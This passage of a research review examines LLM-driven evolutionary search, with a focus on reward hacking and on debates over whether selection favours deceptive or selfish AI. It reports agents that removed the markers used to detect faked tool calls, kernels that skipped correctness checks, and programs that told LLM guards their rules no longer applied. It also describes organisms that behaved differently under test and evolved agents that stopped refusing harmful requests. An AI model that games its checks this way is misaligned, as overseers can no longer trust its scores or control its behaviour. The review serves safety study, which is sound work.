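According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues credit the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao with suggesting most of the open problems behind their discoveries and advising on how to formulate them.

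Current systems are therefore less open-ended than they may appear. They can write almost any program, but they usually can't change the problem it has to solve.

### The case for evolution

The main evidence for ShinkaEvolve is its sample efficiency. It found its record circle packing after 150 programs, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. However, its prompt included the best known score and advice on where to put large and small circles. When Gideoni and colleagues repeated the search, ShinkaEvolve reached the record in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them. Three runs of each are too few to measure the effect, but a claim about sample efficiency should take these hints into account.

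In an earlier version of their work, independent sampling also found the record packing, with 1,000 programs and a different set of hints. ShinkaEvolve needed far fewer programs, which is some evidence for evolution, but the different hints may explain part of the reduction.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) provides a better-controlled comparison, using programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Repeated prompting and evolution used the same model, task prompt and evaluator, and each had ten runs of 64 proposals. Evolution from scratch began with 16 programs, followed by 12 rounds of four mutations. It kept improving as the number of proposals grew, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few proposals. Feedback clearly helped, but the comparison covers only one task.

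*AdaEvolve* (2026) tested which parts of an evolutionary system matter, using circle packing and a signal-processing task. Removing any of the system's adaptive features made the results worse. Results fell most without the written advice that a language model gives when progress stalls. Choosing islands adaptively also helped, but by less.

*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) argues for automated discovery in computer systems research, on problems such as cloud scheduling and database transactions. The field suits this kind of search because a program can score candidate algorithms by running them. The paper mainly compares the discovered algorithms with ones designed by people, which shows that the search can be useful but not whether a simpler search would do as well. It also predicts that researchers will spend more of their time formulating problems and setting directions, which was the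 decisive work in the uncertainty inequality.

Simple methods may also hold up at larger budgets. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems with their most capable agent. Gideoni and colleagues point out that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve in that work, at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Such a pipeline could still cost more per solved problem.

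### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Both methods should use the same language model with the same settings. Researchers can't easily correct for a difference afterwards, because *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that stronger models don't always write better mutations. Smaller models sometimes did better when they reliably made small refinements. Gideoni and colleagues only partly met this requirement, because ShinkaEvolve mixed Gemini 2.5 Pro with cheaper models from the same family, while the baselines used Pro alone.

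The budgets should also match, but equal numbers of proposals can use very different numbers of tokens. Suppose an independent request uses 2,000 tokens and an evolutionary one uses 8,000 because it includes several earlier programs. A hundred evolutionary proposals then use as many tokens as 400 independent ones. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) therefore repeats the comparison with independent sampling using equal token budgets. Time can matter as well. The mathematical baselines took one to three hours per problem because many samples could run at once, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours. RoboPhD's comparison of three optimisers limited evaluations but did not count the resources used to write new agents.

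The evaluator has to be the same too, including the range of solutions it accepts. Someone should rerun the winning programs, since a high score may come from an exploit or an error. In the token study, this check removed a result that had looked five times better, and the ranking based on it no longer held.

Each method should start with the same program and the same information, although the same prompt can favor one method. Both baselines did worse at circle packing with ShinkaEvolve's expert hints than with a plain prompt. The hints may have been written to prevent mistakes typical of ShinkaEvolve. A comparison could use a minimal prompt for every method, or give each the same amount of expert tuning.

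Finally, each method needs several runs, and the way it divides its budget between new runs and longer ones can change the outcome. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reports an average gain of 12.3% over its strongest island baseline just from dividing the model calls differently. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five common tasks, varying the number and length of runs. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with 40. They recommend publishing results across the range of combinations, so that a ranking doesn't depend on one choice of budget.

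## When selection rewards the wrong thing

If an evaluator has a flaw, a variant that exploits it can outscore one that does the job properly, and the search then builds on the exploit. This kind of objective hacking happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM).

### An agent that removed the markers

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history to read, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none of them. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for an agent that didn't do this.

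To detect invented calls, the starting agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, and its final score was its average over them. On each task, an agent earned one point if the log contained no invented calls. If it earned that point, it could earn a second by using tools every time it called the model.

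One of the two agents that stood out over 150 iterations scored 1.67, an average that could come from scores of 2, 2 and 1 on the three tasks. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several fixes, such as deleting a call from the output if no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues found no objective hacking in this agent.

The other agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check relied on those markers and could no longer detect the invented calls.

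The agents couldn't see the checking code while they edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues say that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see it, but give no rates. Hiding the code seems to have reduced hacking, but it didn't prevent it.

The agent may have been tidying the code rather than trying to cheat. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format. Selection would reward the change either way, because the score doesn't depend on why the agent made it.

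### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolved kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors. According to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025), language models wrote and optimised the kernels, and a final stage combined the optimised versions. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks.

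Outsiders soon found that some of these gains weren't real. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the false result to a subtle mistake in the code.

Sakana AI then issued a correction, which *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes in an update. The company said the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

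A search for faster programs depends heavily on that check, because a program can run faster by skipping part of the calculation. If the check misses the omission, the search favours kernels that do less work. AlphaEvolve's search for faster matrix multiplication had less room for this kind of error because it changed only the tiling. The AI CUDA Engineer's language models wrote whole kernels, which allowed larger improvements but also more kinds of error.

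### Loose checks in mathematics

Selection can reward the wrong thing even in mathematics, where a construction either satisfies the conditions or doesn't, because a program often checks the conditions only approximately. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and saw it exploit such approximations.

For example, a task may require a function that is positive everywhere, while the evaluator tests it only at certain points. A function that is negative between those points can still pass.

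Something similar happened on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried. The task was to find a function that, when multiplied by a shifted copy of itself, kept a large area under the curve for every shift between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had already proved that the score, suitably scaled, could not exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas numerically. The search always ended with a very irregular function whose areas the evaluator estimated so inaccurately that the score exceeded the proven limit.

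This error was easy to recognise because the problem has a proven limit, but on a problem without one, a false score like this could be mistaken for a discovery.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with a fixed step width and a limited height. They used this restriction on several related problems, and AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds on all of them. On one, where lower is better, it reduced the bound from 1.5099 to 1.5032.

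Another remedy is to design the score so that any error can only lower it. In one problem, the goal was to find the largest solid that could pass through a corridor with two turns. The evaluator divided the solid into many small cells and counted only those it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. The best solid had an estimated volume of 1.84, but the researchers claimed only the proven 1.81. That was still larger than the volumes of the two earlier candidates, about 1.74 and 1.77.

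A score can also be accurate but cover too few cases. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt called for a method that worked on square grids of any size, but the evaluator tested only grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those, but its results on other sizes were inconsistent.

### Evaluators made of language models

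Georgiev and colleagues also let the evolved programs query other language models, which gave the search a new way to raise its score. In one game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It gained 1,000 units for a correct answer, lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point, and lost 10 each time it queried a model that had access to the function. Each program was tested on about a hundred functions, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model for this role.

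That model had instructions not to reveal the function, but certain questions led it to include the formula in its answer. The best programs then became quicker at extracting it. Restricting the answers to yes or no stopped the leak, but the model often gave wrong answers about complicated functions. The programs ended up better than ones that asked no questions, though less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

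The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. The doors hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third was truthful only about the first door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Cheap language models played the guards.

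AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time. It averaged only $83 because the models playing the guards misunderstood its complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs instead told the guards that their rules no longer applied and that they must tell the truth, and the average reached $110.

The evaluator's first mistake was scoring a correct solution too low. The search could then improve its score only by working around the guards' weaknesses, and manipulating them worked better than explaining the question clearly. An evaluator that rejects good answers can therefore also encourage hacking. Co-Scientist and the judge-based versions of GEPA also use language models to choose winners, so they need checks against the same problem.

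### Two older cases

Researchers met these problems long before they used language models to write mutations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from evolutionary computing. Some results came from fitness functions that didn't measure what the researchers wanted, and others from bugs that the search exploited.

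GenProg repaired software by evolving changes to its code. By one account, it was given a faulty sorting program and had to produce a version whose output was in order. Its repair made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

In another account, Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copied themselves and mutated. To keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that had sped up. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway. The programs had evolved to respond to differences between the test environment and the main one, and stopped copying themselves during the test.

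Ofria made the test look like the normal environment. Some programs then evolved to use their faster behaviour only part of the time, so they sometimes passed by chance. Mutation and selection were enough to produce behaviour that differed under testing, even though the programs had no language model and no understanding of the test.

Lehman and colleagues chose the accounts from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such failures happen. They also point out that researchers usually fix the bug and start again without publishing what happened, so many cases are probably missing from the published record.

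### Losing safety without hacking the score

An agent can also become less safe while doing exactly what its score measures. A coding benchmark, for example, usually doesn't test whether an agent refuses to write malware. A change that makes the agent solve more problems but refuse fewer harmful requests will look like an improvement, even though the benchmark measures coding ability correctly.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of side effect in agents that change through their own experience. They studied the agents' models, memory, workflows and tools.

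In tests, systems that train themselves became less safe. In Absolute-Zero, a language model sets itself coding problems and learns from trying to solve them. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell in every model compared before and after self-training. When the training was repeated and safety measured every ten steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another system, which learned to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

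The memory and workflow experiments left the model's weights unchanged. In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. In the workflow experiment, a search system called AFlow spent 20 iterations improving the steps that an agent used to write code. Shao and colleagues then gave both agents requests for harmful software. They also tried adding a short safety instruction to the evolved agents' prompts:

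| Part that changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The evolved workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and had the model choose one. The model tended to choose the most complete answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous. In one case it chose working malicious code over a version that only printed messages.

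An agent could also learn the wrong lesson from its memory. In a simulated customer-service task, one agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe behaviour rose suddenly after about 60 rounds. This is closer to objective hacking, because the agent was pursuing ratings at the company's expense.

In the tool experiments, eight models each created a tool for one task and then reused it for a similar task with a security risk. On average, 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe. Agents also rarely recognised malicious code hidden in public software, and even the best model refused only 7.3% of the infected projects. The experiments didn't compare these agents with ones that hadn't evolved, so they don't show that evolution caused these serious weaknesses.

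In most of these systems, a single agent learned from its own history, without a population of competing variants. AFlow is closest to the searches in this report because it compares many workflows and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its result comes from one search with one model, and that model already fulfilled over half of the harmful requests at the start. The memory result would also be easier to interpret with a control where the agent read unrelated notes of equal length. Even so, the two experiments show that an agent can lose much of its caution while its model stays the same. Safety training in a frozen model therefore doesn't guarantee that an evolved scaffold around it will be safe.

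### Why a population can make hacking worse

A population gives the search many chances to find an exploit. Suppose each new variant has an independent 0.5% chance of containing one. Among 80 variants, the chance of at least one exploit is about 33%, and among 1,000 it is over 99%.

The real chance that a variant contains an exploit may be higher when language models write the changes, because a model may look for an exploit, while random mutation finds one only by accident. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found explicit hacking by two current coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes many cases this year that look premeditated, with exploits that are more complex and take more steps than before.

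Once an exploit appears, inheritance preserves it. Suppose that 1% of a large population has an exploit that always earns a higher score than honest work, and that children always inherit it. If the search fills each place in the next generation by drawing two variants at random and copying the higher-scoring one, the share with the exploit nearly doubles each generation at first. It reaches about 47% after six generations and over 99% after nine.

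An exploit is more persistent than a lucky score because it works again in every child that inherits it. AmoebaNet's search used ageing to remove models that had scored well by luck, but ageing wouldn't remove an exploit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lineage-based rule might even favour an agent that has one, since its descendants would score well too.

Crossover could also spread exploits. The AI CUDA Engineer's last stage combined parts of different kernels, so a part containing an exploit could have entered new ones. In the *Mendel Gödel Machine*, a failing agent studies how an agent from another lineage passed the same task. If that agent passed by exploiting the test, the failing agent might learn the exploit. The system's instructions call for general improvements, which may help, but it still measures success by whether the task's tests pass. Neither study shows an exploit spreading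 through crossover.

Reward hacking can occur without a population, and some population methods may be less prone to it. Autoresearch, which follows a single line of changes, still exploited its simulator. In one experiment, evolution strategies, which average over many models, avoided the reward hacking seen under GRPO. The risk is greatest when one high-scoring variant can take over the search.

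### Isolation

All agents in the DGM ran in sandboxes, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer, with strict time limits and limited network access. Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour.

The sandbox protected the computer but not the score. The agent that removed the markers edited only its own code, as it was supposed to, but that code also produced the evidence used to evaluate the agent. If a program outside the agent had recorded each tool call instead, the agent would have had no markers to remove.

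Internet access can also undermine a test. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, lists copying reference solutions from the web among the hacks the company found. Poolside trained its models with reinforcement learning rather than evolution, but an evolved agent with web access could do the same.

### Hidden and held-out checks

Hiding the checking code made hacking less frequent in the DGM, but a held-out test protects better. Over one weekend, a Poolside model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks, which served as held-out tests, showed no such jump, so the team looked for an exploit and found one.

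*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) applies the same idea on a larger scale. It analyses thousands of attempts to optimise graphics kernels and algorithms, using three leading models and five agent designs. The agents improve their code against an easily computed measure, while the researchers also score it on held-out realistic tasks. A growing gap between the two scores is a sign of hacking.

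A held-out test works only if it doesn't share the main test's flaws. A second set of tasks scored by the same faulty code, for example, would give the same false result. The test also has to stay out of selection, since agents that happen to exploit it would otherwise have more descendants. Ofria's programs evolved to get past a separate test because it decided which of them survived.

### Lineage records

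The DGM's archive stores each agent's parent and code changes, which made it possible to show the change that removed the markers and trace that agent's lineage back to the start. The record also lets researchers find every descendant of an agent that hacked its evaluation and remove the whole branch. If agents learn from other lineages, the record has to include those links too.

Ofria eventually solved his problem by tracking how fast each program's ancestors had copied themselves, instead of relying on the separate test. He removed any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors in the normal environment.

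Reasoning logs may also help detect reward hacking in language-model agents. MIRI cites an analysis by Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included explicit reasoning about the hack. Someone would still have to read the logs, and the other 28% of episodes would lack this warning.

### Putting safety in the fitness score

Including safety in the score penalizes variants that neglect it, but if its weight is too low, better coding performance can outweigh the penalty. Suppose agent A solves 60% of its coding tasks and refuses 95% of harmful requests, while B solves 65% and refuses 55%. If refusals count for a tenth as much as coding, A gets 60 + 9.5 = 69.5 and B gets 65 + 5.5 = 70.5, so the less safe agent ranks higher. If they count for a fifth as much, A scores higher, 79 to 76. Another option is to require a minimum refusal rate before an agent can become a parent.

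Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to the DGM's evaluation criteria, and their experiment on invented tool calls is a small test of the idea. Selecting for honest tool use produced one agent that invented fewer tool calls and another that defeated the method for detecting them. A safety score can therefore help, but it needs the same protection from hacking as any other score.

Adding safety measures after the search has had limited success. Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model further safety training, which raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. A prompt telling agents to check outside software for danger raised one model's refusals of infected projects from 7.3% to 69.0%, but the prompt instructions in the table above recovered only part of the lost safety. None of these experiments tested whether selecting for safety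 throughout the search would have prevented the decline.

### A selection rule that agents can't edit

An agent that could change the selection rule could give itself more descendants without improving. Zhang and colleagues fixed the DGM's selection rules because evolving them would have needed too much computation, not mainly for safety, and they suggest letting agents change them in future work. They also suggest adding a part that agents can't modify, which could evaluate and stop the rest of the system.

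There is little direct evidence for this safeguard, because no study here compares how often agents hack under fixed rules and under editable ones. The marker case also shows its limit, since the selection rule stayed as the researchers had written it but the agent changed the information the rule used.

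## Whether open-ended selection would favour dangerous agents

The exploits in the last section appeared in searches that people had set up and could stop. If companies keep copying and modifying whichever AI agents do best, the market may also work like an evolutionary search, but one whose fitness score nobody chose. Such a search might favour agents that deceive people or resist being switched off.

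### The conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must differ, offspring must tend to resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others because of how they differ.

A laboratory search is designed to meet all three conditions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents have different code, each child begins as a copy of its parent, and higher-scoring agents tend to have more children.

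A market meets the first two conditions fairly clearly. Agents on sale differ in their models, prompts and tools, and companies build new versions from old ones and imitate their rivals. The third is less obvious, because products don't reproduce. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that adoption and imitation are enough, since a design spreads when more people use it and more developers copy it. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* goes further, using simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce.

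The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to extend the theory beyond biology, separates selection from other causes of change. If each agent has a trait value z and leaves w copies, the average of z changes in one generation by

Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × d)/W

where W is the average number of copies and d is the difference between an agent's offspring and the agent itself. The first term is selection, and is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is bias in the copying. If a language model writes the new prompts and tends to make them longer, prompts will grow even if length brings no advantage.

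The equation holds whether customers, a benchmark or a breeder decides which agents reproduce, and we can't tell from it which traits will win.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the winning traits will often be harmful. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Many different agents will exist, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread faster, so natural selection will act on them.
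2. Companies and armed forces compete, and those that hand more decisions to capable agents will beat those that don't. After months without a visible mistake, people will stop checking the agents' work.
3. An agent with weak constraints has more options. If its only rule is not to get caught breaking the law, it can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can do, and more.
4. Other harmful traits also help a design spread. Customers keep an agent that merely seems useful, and they can't easily remove one that they have come to depend on. An agent with more money and influence achieves more for its owner.
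5. Tests can't remove all of these traits, because an agent may behave well during a test and differently afterwards.
6. The mechanisms that sustain altruism in nature won't protect people. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer. Kin selection favours helping a relative when relatedness exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit, and AIs are much more closely related to each other than to us.
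7. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own design at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, and an AI that takes over someone's job often is too. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) also count an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs.

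This definition is broad enough to cover tools people are glad to have. Selection may well favour selfish AI in this broad sense without favouring agents that would fight their owners. The more alarming conclusion depends on step 3, that breaking rules gives agents an advantage, and step 5, that tests don't catch it.

### How fast corner-cutting could spread

Suppose that 10% of a large population of agents cut corners, for instance by skipping safety checks, that they leave 1.2 times as many copies as careful agents do, and that the copies behave like their parents. The ratio of corner-cutters to careful agents starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After 12 generations it has grown by a factor of 1.2^12, or about 8.9, so the two groups are almost equal in size. After 24 generations, about 90% of the population cuts corners.

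Now suppose an evaluator catches each corner-cutter with probability q and prevents those it catches from leaving copies. The corner-cutters' relative success falls to 1.2 × (1 − q):

| Share caught | Relative number of copies | Corner-cutters after 12 generations |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.20 | 50% |
| 10% | 1.08 | 22% |
| 25% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.02% |

Selection works against corner-cutting if the evaluator catches more than one in six corner-cutters. With a milder penalty that halves the number of copies, it has to catch more than one in three. So an imperfect test can be good enough if the penalty is large compared with the advantage of cutting corners.

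Corner-cutting can still spread if some corner-cutters are harder to catch and their offspring inherit this. Suppose the evaluator catches 25% of one group of corner-cutters, which makes up 9% of the population, but only 5% of a second group, which makes up 1%. The second group leaves 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14 times as many copies as careful agents. At first the test seems to work, and the total share of corner-cutters falls from 10% to about 7% after six generations. But the hard-to-catch group keeps growing, and corner-cutters make up 21% of the population after 24 generations and more than half after 35.

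How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. If companies replaced their models twice a year, 35 generations would take more than 17 years, and people would have time to improve the test. An automated search over scaffolds could run 35 generations in days.

### Tame animals

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. The first step of his argument needs only the three conditions, but his conclusion about selfishness relies on blind selection, as in the wild, where nobody chooses the winners.

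Dog breeding also meets the three conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But people often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them breeding, so many breeds are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this definition, today's AI is domesticated, even when developers use evolutionary search, because people decide which systems to build, copy and release.

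Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would get lethal ones. Breeders have also sometimes made potatoes poisonous by accident because they didn't understand the plant's genes.

They add that technology evolves in a less Darwinian way than animals do, because engineers make large, planned changes and companies borrow ideas from each other, which mixes the lines of descent. The planning matters, but the borrowing is a weaker point. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance by copying genes from other lineages, which helps a useful trait spread faster.

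A selfish agent might hide its selfishness from the breeder. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would do so only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is fair if the agent plans its deception, but selection can also produce deceptive behaviour without a plan, as it did in the self-copying programs in the last section. The hard-to-catch agents in the calculation above also spread only because the test misses them.

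Boudry and Friederich's better objection is that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. The researcher who ran those self-copying programs did notice, and he eventually found a check that worked.

### When the breeders compete

Each AI company may control its own agents without anyone controlling which companies succeed. If customers prefer agents that cut corners, careful companies lose business, and the industry as a whole selects for corner-cutting, even though no company wanted it.

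Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer too, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and its designers don't fully understand how it works.

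Airline passengers have a strong reason to avoid unsafe airlines because they could die in a crash, but someone who buys an AI agent may not suffer from the harm it does. If a sales agent brings in more money by misleading other people, its owner has a reason to keep it. Regulation or liability could penalise the owner, and Boudry and Friederich list both among the pressures that keep technology safe. But then their reply depends on how good those rules are, as well as on people doing the selecting.

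In 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher made the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, warning about systems whose parts and learning rules can themselves evolve. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. This resembles the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

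In *Reply to Boudry*, a response to Boudry's critical commentary, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can fail even under human control. People can test complex systems only by their behaviour, they write, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, an agent that fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without a failure. Over a million tasks in use, it would fail about 100 times.

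Boudry, in *What Does AI Want*, responds that breeders have nearly always selected on visible behaviour, since they knew nothing about genes. He also argues that a language model's deception doesn't serve the model's interests, because the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone, whereas an animal's deception affects how many offspring it leaves.

That may be true of a single conversation with a finished model, but not of every evolutionary search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, removing the markers for invented tool calls raised an agent's score, and selection favours higher scores. A commercial agent can be in a similar position if its developer keeps the versions that users rate most highly. Neither case requires the agent to want anything.

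Both sides think the ecosystem scenario, in which superintelligent agents reproduce and compete without supervision, would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call it a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree about how close this scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this ability didn't come from evolution but makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

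Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone can measure it. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would examine the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities. It would be most useful for cases between the two, such as an agent that is allowed to start copies of itself within a spending limit.

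Neither side has settled the question. Boudry and Friederich are right that the three conditions alone don't lead to selfishness, as domestic animals show. But their argument is reassuring only about traits that breeders can see and have a reason to reject. Hendrycks gives good reasons to think that breeders might not see some harmful traits, or might have no reason to reject them, but no evidence that these traits would spread faster than people could improve their tests.

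### Novelty, control and archives

Open-ended search aims to keep producing new kinds of variant, which makes it harder for designers to know what to test for. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a tension between creativity and control. A search for faster sorting programs has a known goal, so its designers can write most of the checks in advance. If a search instead rewards agents for being unlike earlier ones, its designers can't list in advance the behaviours they'll need to check, and the more the search succeeds, the further its agents move from the cases they anticipated.

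*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that constraints that worked early in a search may stop working later, so people have to keep updating them. Suppose an agent starts with tools for editing files, and its safety tests cover only file editing. Fifty generations later, a descendant has a tool for starting other agents. It can pass all the old tests, but none of them covers what the new agents might do.

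The same paper argues that open-endedness also changes alignment, the problem of making a system act on human values. The usual approach assumes that people wrote a fixed objective, but an open-ended system's objectives can shift as it runs. Hyperagents are a step toward this because they can rewrite the part of themselves that proposes changes, though people still set their tasks.

An archive makes lineages traceable and lets people restart such a search from an agent that didn't yet have a worrying trait. Variety can also help with oversight, because agents with different designs are less likely to share a flaw, so a disagreement between them may reveal one.

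Both features also have drawbacks. An archive keeps dangerous variants available as parents unless someone removes them. A complete archive is also useful only if someone can examine it fast enough, which gets harder as the search speeds up. Hendrycks compares a varied population to a field planted with several kinds of seed, which a single disease is less likely to destroy. A varied population of harmful agents would be harder to eliminate for the same reason.

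Supporters of open-ended search accept much of this. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) says that solutions to the safety problems are minimum requirements, and that a powerful system without them isn't worth building. It recommends working on safety and open-endedness together, because the solutions may depend on how the system works.

### Selection among language-model agents

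Researchers have begun to test these ideas on small populations. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used the Donor Game, in which one player gives up resources and another gains more than the first loses. Everyone does better if everyone gives, but each player does best by receiving without giving. Players can see how others have behaved recently, so a player can benefit from a reputation for generosity.

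After each generation, the half of the agents with the most resources survived. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. Selection for individual success can therefore increase or decrease cooperation under the same rules, depending on the model. Hendrycks doubts that reciprocity would protect people from much more capable AIs. This experiment doesn't test that, because all the players were equals.

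The cause of the changes is also uncertain. Vallinder and Hughes note that the changes might come from how the models rewrite strategies rather than from selection. The second term of the Price equation represents this rewriting effect.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added a control for this. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, involving two products of five-digit numbers. An agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers created two markets:

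- In the accuracy market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid 1 unit for each token it wrote.

The program replaced each bankrupt agent by picking a parent from the five most profitable survivors and having a language model rewrite the parent's prompt. The neutral control had no money, and each round the program replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents. The agents never learned the payment rules or their results, so they couldn't plan around them.

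An agent broke even with 80% accuracy in the accuracy market, or with 100 tokens per answer in the token market. At the start, the average agent fell well short of both and would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds. These are the averages over ten runs of each version:

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
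| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the token market, accuracy collapsed although the rules did not reward wrong answers. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, so selection against token use also removed the working. The surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

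The control shows why the second term of the Price equation matters. Accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. The rise in the control wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but the rewriting model may tend to produce more careful prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute both changes in the token market to selection. In the accuracy market, they attribute the higher accuracy to selection, but not the higher token use. The token market result is more convincing because selection there had to overcome any tendency towards more careful prompts.

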